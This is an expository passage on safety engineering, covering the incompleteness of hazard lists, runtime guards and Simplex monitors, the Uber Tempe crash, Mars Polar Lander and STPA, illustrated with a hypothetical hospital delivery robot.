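Reliability tends to overstate a team's performance because its denominator leaves out hazards that everybody missed. Coverage has the same weakness, and it also doesn't penalize a method for missing hazards outside its search pattern, such as the blocked fire door for an FMEA. Validity uses evidence from outside the experiment, but accident reports accumulate slowly, and a machine may reach the end of its life without revealing all its hazards.

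### Lists against reported incidents

Shebl and colleagues could match 13 of the 22 incident reports to the antibiotic teams' lists. Of the other nine, seven involved doses that staff had omitted and two involved prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. Omitted doses were the most common type of failure in the reports, and neither team had listed them.

The reports dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009, so the teams could in principle have looked up most of the omitted doses, and this was not a test of prediction. Shebl and colleagues therefore suggest that teams use incident databases and audits as well as their own experience. The reports are also a poor sample of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records.

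A cancer centre in north-west England obtained a similar result. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a team of seven that listed 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy in about 30 hours of combined staff time. Of 38 incidents reported over two years, 13 matched nothing on the list. Six of these were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were scheduled images that staff did not take. The other two were a failure to tell a patient about a change in treatment and a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

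None of the 38 incidents harmed a patient, and Gilmore and Rowbottom rated the unpredicted ones low in severity. They note a similar result in an earlier radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues, where an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents and the missed ones were also found to be mild.

The gaps tend to involve omitted or delayed actions, though. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their team talked mainly about wrong actions and neglected missing or late ones, and the antibiotic teams' largest gap was doses that nobody gave. HAZOP guide words such as "no" and "late" prompt a team to consider such cases directly, so adding HAZOP as a second method can partly correct this weakness.

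Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops*, because they collected incident reports after the list was finished. Their hospital in Erlangen, Germany, had already identified 23 failure modes in its standard radiotherapy process. From September 2022, staff could report an incident by pressing the button for one of these failure modes or by opening a new issue. By mid-December 2023, staff had submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis. Of those, 91 matched 11 of the listed failure modes, and nobody reported the other 12. The other 42 reports matched nothing on the list and led the hospital to add 16 failure modes.

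About 32% of reports matched no failure on the list, close to the 34% at the English cancer centre and not far below the 41% in the antibiotic study. The buttons may have lowered this share by encouraging staff to pick a listed failure, although a safety officer checked the new issues against the list.

Kornek and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that missed failures are usually minor. The 16 new failure modes had risk priority numbers similar to those of the original 23, with no statistically significant difference. One new failure mode was the creation of a second record for a patient who had already received radiotherapy. If staff mistype the patient's birthday, they may not find the old record and may plan a treatment without accounting for the earlier dose.

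That result is weaker than it sounds. The risk priority number has the arithmetical faults already described, and the hospital scored severity by the worst possible outcome rather than the actual one. Most of the 304 reports described inconveniences, and only six described adverse events. The study does show that hospital staff kept finding failures that their experts considered worth adding to the list.

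Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, where people carry out much of the process and can improvise. Engineers might list a delivery robot's hazards more completely, because its task has fewer steps and depends more on physics. But the robot also works in a hospital, among the same staff and under the same time pressure, so its list has to include what they do around it.

### How much risk the known causes leave out

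Two engineers working with NASA have proposed a way to include unknown causes in the calculation. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start from a fault tree and add an extra branch for "unknown causes" under an OR gate. They write P_K for the probability of failure from known causes, P_U for the probability from unknown causes and P_T for the total. If known and unknown causes are independent,

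P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U.

Rearranging gives

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

If the total P_T is 0.3 and the fault tree accounts for P_K = 0.1, then P_U = 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Everett and Dezfuli treat both inputs as uncertain, with averages of 0.3 and 0.1, and their simulation gives an average P_U of 0.23. They call P_K / P_T, the share of risk the fault tree accounts for, the completeness of the analysis, and in this example it is one third.

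The delivery robot's fault tree predicted that it would hit someone on about one trip in 9,900. Suppose records from similar robots showed one hit in 3,000 trips. Unknown causes would then produce a hit on about one trip in 4,300, and the tree would account for only 30% of the risk. With probabilities this small, the denominator hardly matters, so subtracting the predicted rate from the recorded rate would be enough.

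P_T is hard to obtain, and it has to come from outside the fault tree. Everett and Dezfuli take it from experience with similar systems. For example, the best launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so they think it reasonable to doubt that a new one will fail less than once in 500. The studies of overlapping lists also give good grounds to suspect that a new robot's list is incomplete, even if nobody can put a number on the robot's total risk. Everett and Dezfuli therefore go too far when they add that anyone with no belief about the total has no grounds to suspect unknown causes at all.

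The best-documented comparison of early and later risk estimates is for NASA's Space Shuttle. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected estimates of the probability of losing the crew on a single flight. Several came from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses fault trees and similar diagrams to add up the probabilities of accident scenarios.

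| When analysts made the estimate | Probability of losing the crew | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Greater use of data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | PRA of limited scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar PRA, without integrating the Shuttle's main elements |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRA, after the Columbia accident |

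In 2011, analysts used the full model to calculate the risk of earlier flights. For the first flight, in 1981, they got 1 in 12. The 1982 estimate was therefore about 80 to 800 times too low, while the 1983 estimate, which relied more on data, was only about three times too low. The estimates from 1995 onwards are for a Shuttle that NASA had already improved, so they can't be compared directly with the 1981 figure.

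At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, we would expect about two losses in the first 25 flights. NASA lost one Shuttle, Challenger, on the 25th, which is consistent with the estimate but far too little evidence to confirm it.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed PRA would have predicted just before Challenger's last flight. They took the 2011 results and reset the two risks behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents to their much lower present-day values, as though neither accident had happened. By this estimate, a detailed PRA would have captured about a fifth of the actual risk. This assumes that analysts at the time would have rated those two risks as low as later analysts did after the redesigns.

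However, NASA knew before the accidents that the booster's O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues call these risks "underappreciated" and blame poor checks on the models and overconfidence after earlier successes. So even a list that names every important hazard can give a badly wrong picture of the risk.

The ratio is similar for nuclear power, but it is based on much less data. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents that melted a core, or about one in 5,000 reactor-years. The first full PRA of reactors, published in 1975, had predicted one in 20,000. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only one of the accidents, Fukushima, to a cause that the analysis had covered. Even if the prediction had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance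 of three or more accidents. The prediction was also for American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude from these cases and the records of early rockets that, in a complex system with little operating experience, unknown and underappreciated risks together are typically about four times as large as known risks. The ratio varies widely. The total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which were developed in a great hurry. Total and known risk were about equal for the American Delta, which engineers built from an older rocket after replacing its unreliable parts. The gap between total and known risk should be smaller for a delivery robot based on a model that has worked in hospitals for years than for an entirely new one.

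Experience closes the gap only if somebody acts on it. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk did not fall appreciably over its first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed the main sources of risk. The risk fell in steps, after events such as the loss of Challenger and Columbia had made those sources obvious. It also rose when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator, and more debris struck the orbiter as a result. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the risk of losing the crew by about 80%.

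## What a guard can stop once its list is fixed

Once engineers finish a guard, its program contains everything they learned about hazards. What it can prevent then depends on how four sets of states overlap.

Let x stand for the state of the delivery robot and its surroundings at one moment, including people, doors and the floor. The sensors turn x into readings s(x), and the guard acts when those readings meet its trigger. The four sets are:

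- H, the hazardous states
- L, the states that match an entry on the hazard list
- D, the states that the sensors can distinguish from harmless ones
- R, the states from which the protective action still works in time

Designers can count on the guard only for states in all four sets (H ∩ L ∩ D ∩ R). It may stop others by luck. For example, if the robot snags a patient's drip line, a hazard that nobody listed, the drip stand might fall against the bumper and stop the robot.

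The hazard of a robot parking across a fire door is missing only from L. The robot's navigation software tracks its position, so comparing that position with a floor plan would reveal the problem, and the robot could clear the door by driving on. Nobody programmed this comparison because the hazard wasn't on the list.

A patient who has fallen in a corridor shows a gap in D. "Too close to a person for its speed" is on the list, but if the scanner's beam travels 30 centimetres above the floor and the patient lies below it, the readings are the same as in an empty corridor. In symbols, s(x) = s(y) for a hazardous state x and a harmless state y, so a guard that works only from readings has to treat the two alike. It must either miss the patient or slow the robot in every empty corridor. The opposite problem can occur with the drop sensor. If a black doormat absorbs the infrared light, no reflection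 comes back and the robot brakes on level floor. Better programming can't fix either problem, because the readings don't contain the information the guard needs.

A wet floor shows a gap in R. On a dry floor the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop from full speed, so the designers aimed the drop sensor that far ahead. If water halves the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.2 metres. The sensor detects the stair, the guard fires and the brake engages, but the robot still goes over the edge at about 0.7 metres per second.

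### Working out whether there is time to act

Much of the research on the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a complex controller to a trusted one, concerns the set R, which is close to what Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in R recoverable, meaning that the trusted controller can take over in any of them and keep the system in R from then on.

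The switch has to happen before the system leaves the recoverable states. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, describes designs that switch at the boundary of this region. Since a monitor checks the boundary only at intervals, designers commonly move it inwards by the furthest the system could travel between two checks. If the delivery robot's guard runs ten times a second, the robot can cover 10 centimetres between checks. The drop sensor would then have to detect a stair 80 centimetres ahead, unless the designers had already included this delay in the reaction time.

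*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a monitor that rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command without having to judge whether it is a good one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the simpler one can keep it stable.

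Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unverified program rearranges the items, while a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The system therefore gives correct results no matter what does the fast sorting, even if it is a person.

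The sorting example works so well because its requirements are complete. The output must contain the same items, in order, by the deadline. A hospital robot has no comparably complete definition of "safe". Sha therefore limits the claim to properties that hold "under a given fault model".

According to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, the guarantee requires a mathematical model of the machine, a written specification and a proof that the trusted controller satisfies it. Many papers assume the proof, but Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the architecture guarantees nothing without it. The usual proof methods also overestimate the range of states the machine might reach, which makes the recoverable region look smaller than it is, so the trusted controller takes over when it doesn't need to.

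Their remedy is to enlarge the region while the machine runs. When the complex controller proposes a command that would leave the known region, the trusted controller takes over. A program then tries to prove that the trusted controller could have handled the resulting state. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state to the region and no longer interferes there. If it fails, the program looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the region. Maderbacher and colleagues applied this to a car on a race track. The method enlarges R but doesn't change L, because the specification stays as written.

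Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that skip the advance proof. The guard repeatedly calculates where the backup manoeuvre would take the machine from its current state, and keeps the latest safe trajectory ready in case it has to act. These designs also rely on an accurate model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is still limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

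*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller, so the trusted controller and the switching logic have to run correctly. A physical fault such as a worn brake can also change how the machine responds, so that a region calculated for the healthy machine no longer applies.

### How much harm remains

The four sets describe what a working guard can stop, but guards also fail. A short formula accounts for both. Suppose situations that would end in a loss without a guard arise at a rate λ. The guard covers a share c of them, meaning that they are on its list and its sensors can detect them early enough for its action to work. In a covered situation, the guard succeeds with probability r.

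The situations outside its coverage cause losses at a rate λ(1 − c). Those it covers but fails to stop add λc(1 − r). The guard may also cause harm itself, for instance by braking in front of someone pushing a heavy trolley, at a rate φ. The total is

λ[(1 − c) + c(1 − r)] + φ.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume 100 dangerous situations per million hours and a guard that causes no harm.

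| Share covered (c) | Success when called on (r) | Losses per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 15.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.9999 | 15.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 5.95 |

The guard in the second row is a hundred times less likely to fail when called on than the guard in the first, yet losses fall by only about 5%. Even a perfect guard would leave 15 losses. Keeping the original guard but extending its coverage by ten percentage points removes more than 60% of the losses. When coverage is nearly complete, improving reliability helps more than extending coverage. At c = 0.999, the same improvement in reliability cuts losses from 1.10 to 0.11.

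In this formula, c is a share of the risk. Most studies of completeness measure the share of hazards that are on a list, so their results can't be used as c. The formula also treats every loss as equally bad, so a designer would have to weight losses by severity to count a death as worse than a bruise.

The value of c also depends on how people use the machine. If a new planner sends the robot along a corridor with more fire doors, c falls even if the guards stay the same. This limits one of the main advantages of guards, which is that engineers don't have to recheck them when the controller changes. The proof that a guard meets its specification remains valid, but the share of the risk that the guard covers may change.

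An additional guard is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than it causes. A guard that raised c from 0.85 to 0.90, with r at 0.99, would prevent about five losses per million hours, so it would have to add less than that to φ.

### Listing hazards instead of causes

Most of the evidence on incomplete lists counts failure modes, or scenarios that pair a cause with a consequence. Defenders of guards can reasonably reply that a guard may not need a list of either. The delivery robot's bumper stops it on contact, whether the cause was an outdated map, a software fault, an intruder on the hospital network or a child running round a corner. The causes may be endless, but each can lead to a collision injury only by bringing the robot into contact with a person. The team then needs to complete only the list of hazards, which is short, and it has a much better chance of completing a list of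 ten than one of 400.

Computer security offers a formal version of this argument. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether engineers could use a security kernel, a small trusted component that guarantees the security of a whole system, to guarantee safety as well. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out two conditions that Rushby's kind of kernel must meet. Every variable in the safety condition P has to be under the kernel's control, and P has to survive anything the rest of the system does:

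∀α ∈ op*: P(α).

Here op* contains every possible sequence of operations, inside or outside the kernel. A kernel that meets this condition needs no list of causes, because P holds after every one of these sequences.

Ammann applied the idea to traffic lights, where one safety condition is that conflicting directions never have green together. American traffic lights already had a separate hardware guard, the Malfunction Management Unit, which monitors the signals and forces the junction into a flashing mode if they conflict. The defenders are right in this case, because the unit works whether the conflict comes from a programming error or from a short circuit that lights a lamp nobody switched on.

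The same device also checks the time between the end of one direction's green and the start of a conflicting one, but it applies a single minimum of 2.6 seconds to every junction. Suppose a traffic engineer decides that one junction needs four seconds of yellow and two more with every light red. If a fault shortens the total to five seconds, the device still accepts it. The hazard is on its list and it can measure the interval, but it has no information about the junction to show that five seconds is too short there.

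Ammann proposes a second guard inside the controller's software, where each junction's timings are available. That guard would catch the five-second error before it reached the lights. It couldn't detect a short circuit, because it checks commands and not lamps, so Ammann also keeps the hardware unit.

A guard that triggers regardless of cause still misses several other hazards. It has no trigger for the blocked fire door, because that hazard isn't on the list. The fallen patient is out of the scanner's reach. Even the bumper depends on a kind of list, because designers still have to think of all the ways contact can happen. Its strip runs round the base, so if the cabinet door swings open and hits someone at chest height, the bumper registers nothing.

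Causes also matter because they determine how quickly a hazard develops. The speed cap's 2-metre range is enough for someone who walks towards the robot but not for a nurse who runs. The wet floor is worse, because it weakens the brake the guard relies on. Designers who work from hazards can therefore ignore most causes, but they need to know which act fastest and which disable the guard. This is much less work than listing every cause, but it still requires looking beyond the hazards themselves.

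The choice of hazards remains. Ammann calls the process of deriving the right safety conditions crucial and leaves it outside the paper's scope.

### Wrong acts and omissions

A guard cannot enforce some requirements even when they are on the list and the sensors work. The main result on this also comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do later.

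Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only what theorists call safety properties. The term is narrower than the everyday word. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right. If Γ is the set of executions that obey the rule, then for any execution σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

In words, if σ breaks the rule, then its first i steps, for some i, already break it, whatever continuation τ follows. "The robot never drives over an edge" is such a rule. "The robot eventually delivers every medicine" is instead a liveness property, a requirement that something good must happen. No finite number of steps can break it, because a late medicine might still arrive.

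Schneider gives the example of a shop that takes a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything except serve that customer, but it can't make the shop serve, because the shop can stop. Similarly, the delivery robot's guards can keep it from hitting anyone while it carries insulin, but they can't make it reach the ward, and a patient can be injured if the insulin doesn't arrive.

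Adding a deadline can turn a rule into a safety property. "The robot never blocks a fire exit for more than 30 seconds" is one, because any violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider shows that a monitor may still be unable to enforce such a rule, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. Suppose the manufacturer adds the fire door to the list and gives the robot a guard that detects it. If the guard cuts the drive power after the robot has blocked the door for 29 seconds, the robot stays there and breaks the rule a second later.

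To enforce that rule, the guard must be able to act on its own, for example by driving the robot clear. Monitors that can add actions can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt. Maderbacher and colleagues' method covers requirements of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within t seconds", provided the trusted controller can be proved to respond in time. But a guard that drives the robot needs working wheels, a map and a clear path, so it is harder to verify than one that cuts the power. This weakens the argument that guards are trustworthy because they are simple.

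Rushby had reached a similar conclusion less formally. A kernel can guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur", meaning that the system won't do certain wrong things. Rushby does not claim the same for failures to act. Schneider reads this as the same division between safety and liveness, and sees no obstacle to using such monitors in safety-critical machines, whose requirements are mostly safety properties.

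Schneider's analysis also supports stacking guards. If each monitor can only halt the program, several running together enforce all their rules, so a designer can build one for each hazard. A designer can also replace a rule with a stricter one, since a program that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original. But stricter rules make the system less useful, and the strictest would forbid everything, producing the motionless robot that LAAS's permissiveness requirement rules out.

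Writing the rule correctly is a separate problem. One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor enforces this rule only if its designers have identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The case of the open cabinet door that strikes someone above the bumper involves the same kind of omission.

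### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

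The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It also had no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only for someone it had continuously tracked as a pedestrian.

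Jaywalkers were missing from the software's list of hazards, although people at Uber knew about them. The company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, their human operators reported occasionally meeting jaywalkers, and the operators' training covered the situation.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away by a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. At the roughly 9 metres per second squared that the police considered possible on that road, it would have needed about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. So whether the car was still in a recoverable state depended on how hard the designers allowed it to brake.

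The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause to prevent false alarms from causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, an attempt to reduce φ in the formula above. The pause was meant to give the software time to confirm the danger, or the operator time to take over. When it ended, the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had also designed the software not to brake at full strength if doing so would only soften a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

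The operator was the last safeguard, and the NTSB found that she had been streaming a video on her phone. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted an independent guard, automatic emergency braking that responds to a person or cyclist on a collision course, whether or not there is a crosswalk. Uber's system switched this braking off whenever the computer was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

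Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the crash on a test track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

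This is good evidence for guards that respond to hazards whatever their cause. Volvo's guard didn't depend on anyone having thought of jaywalkers, whereas Uber's emergency braking did, because it relied on the same predicted paths as the driving software. The delivery robot's planner and speed cap similarly rely on the same scanner.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's braking left on, after changing its own radars' frequency to prevent interference. Its software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and could brake hard even when braking would only reduce the force of a crash. Uber also phased out the one-second pause and changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

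## How STAMP and STPA explain accidents in which nothing breaks

Much of what went wrong in the Tempe crash followed from rules that Uber's developers wrote deliberately, such as the one-second pause before braking. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers such accidents as well as those that begin with a broken part.

### The control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The delivery robot's planner is a controller, and its controlled process is the robot's movement through the hospital. The planner sends commands through the motors and brakes and receives feedback from the scanner and wheel sensors.

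Every controller also has a process model, its representation of the current state of the thing it controls. The planner's process model is a set of variables in memory, such as the robot's position and the positions of people nearby. A person's process model is usually called a mental model. Thomas's definition of a process model also includes the state the controller is aiming for and the ways the process can change. A controller applies its rules only to this model, so a sensible rule can produce a dangerous command when the model is wrong.

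Leveson and Thomas give four ways feedback can leave a controller with a wrong model. The feedback may be false, the controller may misread or ignore correct feedback, the feedback may come late or not at all, or the designers may never have provided it. Their example of missing feedback comes from the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft comes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The better remedy was to change the simulator's software, though an engineer who studied only the broken part would have fitted stronger pedals.

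In a component interaction accident, parts that each work as designed combine to cause a loss. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a US Navy pilot who was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. The weapons software had a rule to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed the test plan and the software had worked as designed, but apparently nobody involved knew about the substitution rule.

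STAMP defines safety by constraints on the behaviour of the whole system, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A loss occurs when the system's controls fail to enforce a constraint, whether because a valve broke or two working parts interacted badly. Leveson also measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

### From the machine to the regulator

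Control loops usually sit one above another. Leveson and Thomas point out that if every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon, however well each crew flew. Air traffic controllers therefore instruct the crews, the crews command the aircraft's automation, and the automation commands the engines and brakes. Safe separation is an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the aircraft behave together, so nobody can find it by inspecting a single aircraft.

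The hierarchy continues up to managers and regulators. A hospital manager's commands to the people who run the delivery robots include schedules, approved routes and training, and the feedback includes incident reports and delivery records. Managers have process models too. If porters stop reporting blocked corridors because nobody responds, the manager will conclude that the robots have stopped blocking them.

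Leveson separates three levels of causes. The lowest level consists of the events themselves, such as an explosion. The middle level consists of the conditions that led directly to those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed an alarm. The highest level consists of the reasons those conditions existed, such as complacency, pressure to produce or poor control of changes. Leveson argues that addressing the highest level prevents the most accidents, because the same weaknesses contribute to many different events. Leveson traces the causes of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant, for instance, from the reactor up to the government's inspectors.

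In STAMP, "control" includes backup parts and interlocks, but also training, insurance, law and company culture. This breadth lets engineers put hardware, software and people in one diagram. It also lets an investigator describe almost any past accident as a case of inadequate control, so a convincing description of one is only weak evidence for the model. A stronger test is whether analysts who use the model find hazards before an accident.

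Leveson introduced STAMP in a 2004 paper, "A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems," and developed it in the 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Her work built on that of two earlier writers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend so tightly on each other that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. In 1997, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described safety as a control problem for a hierarchy running from lawmakers to workers, in which pressure to save money and effort moves everyday work towards the limits of safety.

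### A reliable part can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses. The two often go together (a worn brake is both unreliable and dangerous), but a system can have one without the other.

The delivery robot's drop sensor is unreliable if dust keeps covering its lens, but in a wide, empty corridor this only causes a needless stop. The robot's brake might work on all of a million stop commands, including one that leaves the robot blocking a fire exit. In that case the robot is unsafe even though the brake is perfectly reliable. Thomas draws this distinction as two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that involve a failure and one for scenarios that are unsafe. Making parts more reliable reduces the number of scenarios in the first circle but does not prevent the unsafe scenarios outside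 it.

A reliability engineer could fairly say that the robot failed by not keeping the exit clear, but this assumes that someone had already written "keep exits clear" into the specification. In practice, the dispute is about how engineers find the missing requirement.

Thomas argues that flawed requirements, like software errors, should not be assigned probabilities, and that any figure other than 0% or 100% shows only that the engineers lack knowledge they should get. This goes too far, because a team has limited time, and an estimate such as Everett and Dezfuli's for unknown causes can help it decide whether to keep looking or to delay a launch. But Thomas is right that the estimate doesn't identify which requirement to fix.

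Leveson and Thomas trace the older methods' weakness to the way they divide a system into parts. This works if the parts act independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can study in pairs and then add up. An engineer can find a system's weight this way, by weighing each part and summing the results. The conditions fail for a planner and a guard, which affect each other through feedback. When the guard stops the robot, it changes the planner's sensor readings, which change the planner's next command and perhaps what the guard must handle a second later.

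### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. According to *Entry, Descent And Landing*, the mission's published plan, the engines would slow the lander to about 2.4 metres per second for the last few metres. Sensors in its footpads would then detect the ground, and the software would switch the engines off.

The shutdown worked much like a guard. A signal from a footpad triggered it, and its protective action was to cut the engines, which could have damaged the lander if they kept firing on the ground. The assumed safe state was "engines off", which is safe only on the ground.

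The legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt made the sensors briefly give the same signal as a touchdown. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software was not supposed to be running then, but its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. According to Dr. Dobb's, the software probably shut the engines down as soon as it began to use the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, and the lander would then have hit the surface at 22 metres per second. A fall from rest at that height on Mars would end at only about 17 metres per second, so the lander must still have been descending at roughly 14 when the engines stopped.

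This explanation is the most probable but not certain, because the lander sent back no data from its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board also found other causes plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design. The evidence for an early shutdown comes from tests. Spaceflight Now reports that the sensors tripped in four of five leg deployments on a similar lander built for a 2001 mission.

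Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, follows the accident around the control loop.

1. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, within the limits that the design allowed.
2. The sensors reported a touchdown, as they were meant to for a vibration of that size.
3. The software's process model changed to "on the ground" while the lander was in the air.
4. The software commanded the engines to shut down, which was the right command for a lander on the ground.

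Thomas contrasts this with a hypothetical assessment based on failures. If the software needed three sensors to agree before it cut the engines, an analyst might put the chance of all three failing together at one in a billion. But one deployment can shake all three legs at once, so the sensors can wrongly agree without any of them failing. The delivery robot's fault tree had a similar error because of the shared scanner, but there the common cause was a failure.

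Thomas says the software "did as specified", but accounts differ on what the specification required. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* reports that no software requirement called for clearing false signals before using the sensor data. Dr. Dobb's says the software was required to ignore such events, but the requirement didn't describe them, so the programmers did not properly allow for them. In the second account, the software arguably violated a vague requirement, which a critic could call an ordinary software defect. In both accounts, no part of the lander had broken, and the software requirements left out information that engineers elsewhere on the project had.

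Testing could also have revealed the problem. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, ran a full deployment test before launch, but the touchdown sensors gave no signal because a design error had left them miswired. Engineers corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the software could withstand brief false signals.

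According to Thomas, the mission's safety assessment used fault trees and a version of FMEA, and it overlooked the need to block an engine cut-off unless the landing signal was still active. That counts against the assessment, but less clearly against the methods. "Sensor signals touchdown in flight" is a natural entry in an FMEA worksheet, and engineers already knew about the signal. Thomas also had the benefit of hindsight. The case better supports the narrower claim that checking each part against its own specification can miss a combination that causes an accident, even when every part passes.

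### STPA on the delivery robot

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, has four steps. An invented analysis of the delivery robot shows how they work.

In step 1, the people with a stake in the system say which losses they can't accept. For the robot, these people could be patients, porters, the fire officer and the manufacturer. They might name injury or death (L-1), damage to the robot or the building (L-2), and treatment that comes too late (L-3). The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to these losses.

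- **H-1:** The robot is too close to a person or object for its speed. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-2:** The robot is going over an edge or toppling. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-3:** The robot is obstructing a route that people urgently need. [L-1, L-3]
- **H-4:** The robot is late with an urgent medicine. [L-3]

The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For example, H-3 becomes "the robot must not obstruct a route that people urgently need". The robot's four original guards deal only with H-1 and H-2.

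**Step 2: the control structure.** The analysts draw every controller, including the guard, with its commands and feedback. To keep the example short, the table combines the three guards that stop the robot into one and leaves out the speed cap.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Approve routes and delivery times | Incident reports and delivery records |
| Porters and ward staff | Send or recall the robot | A status screen |
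| Planner | Set route and speed | Scanner, wheel sensors and map position |
| Guard | Stop: cut drive power and hold the brake | Contact strip, drop sensor and tilt sensor |

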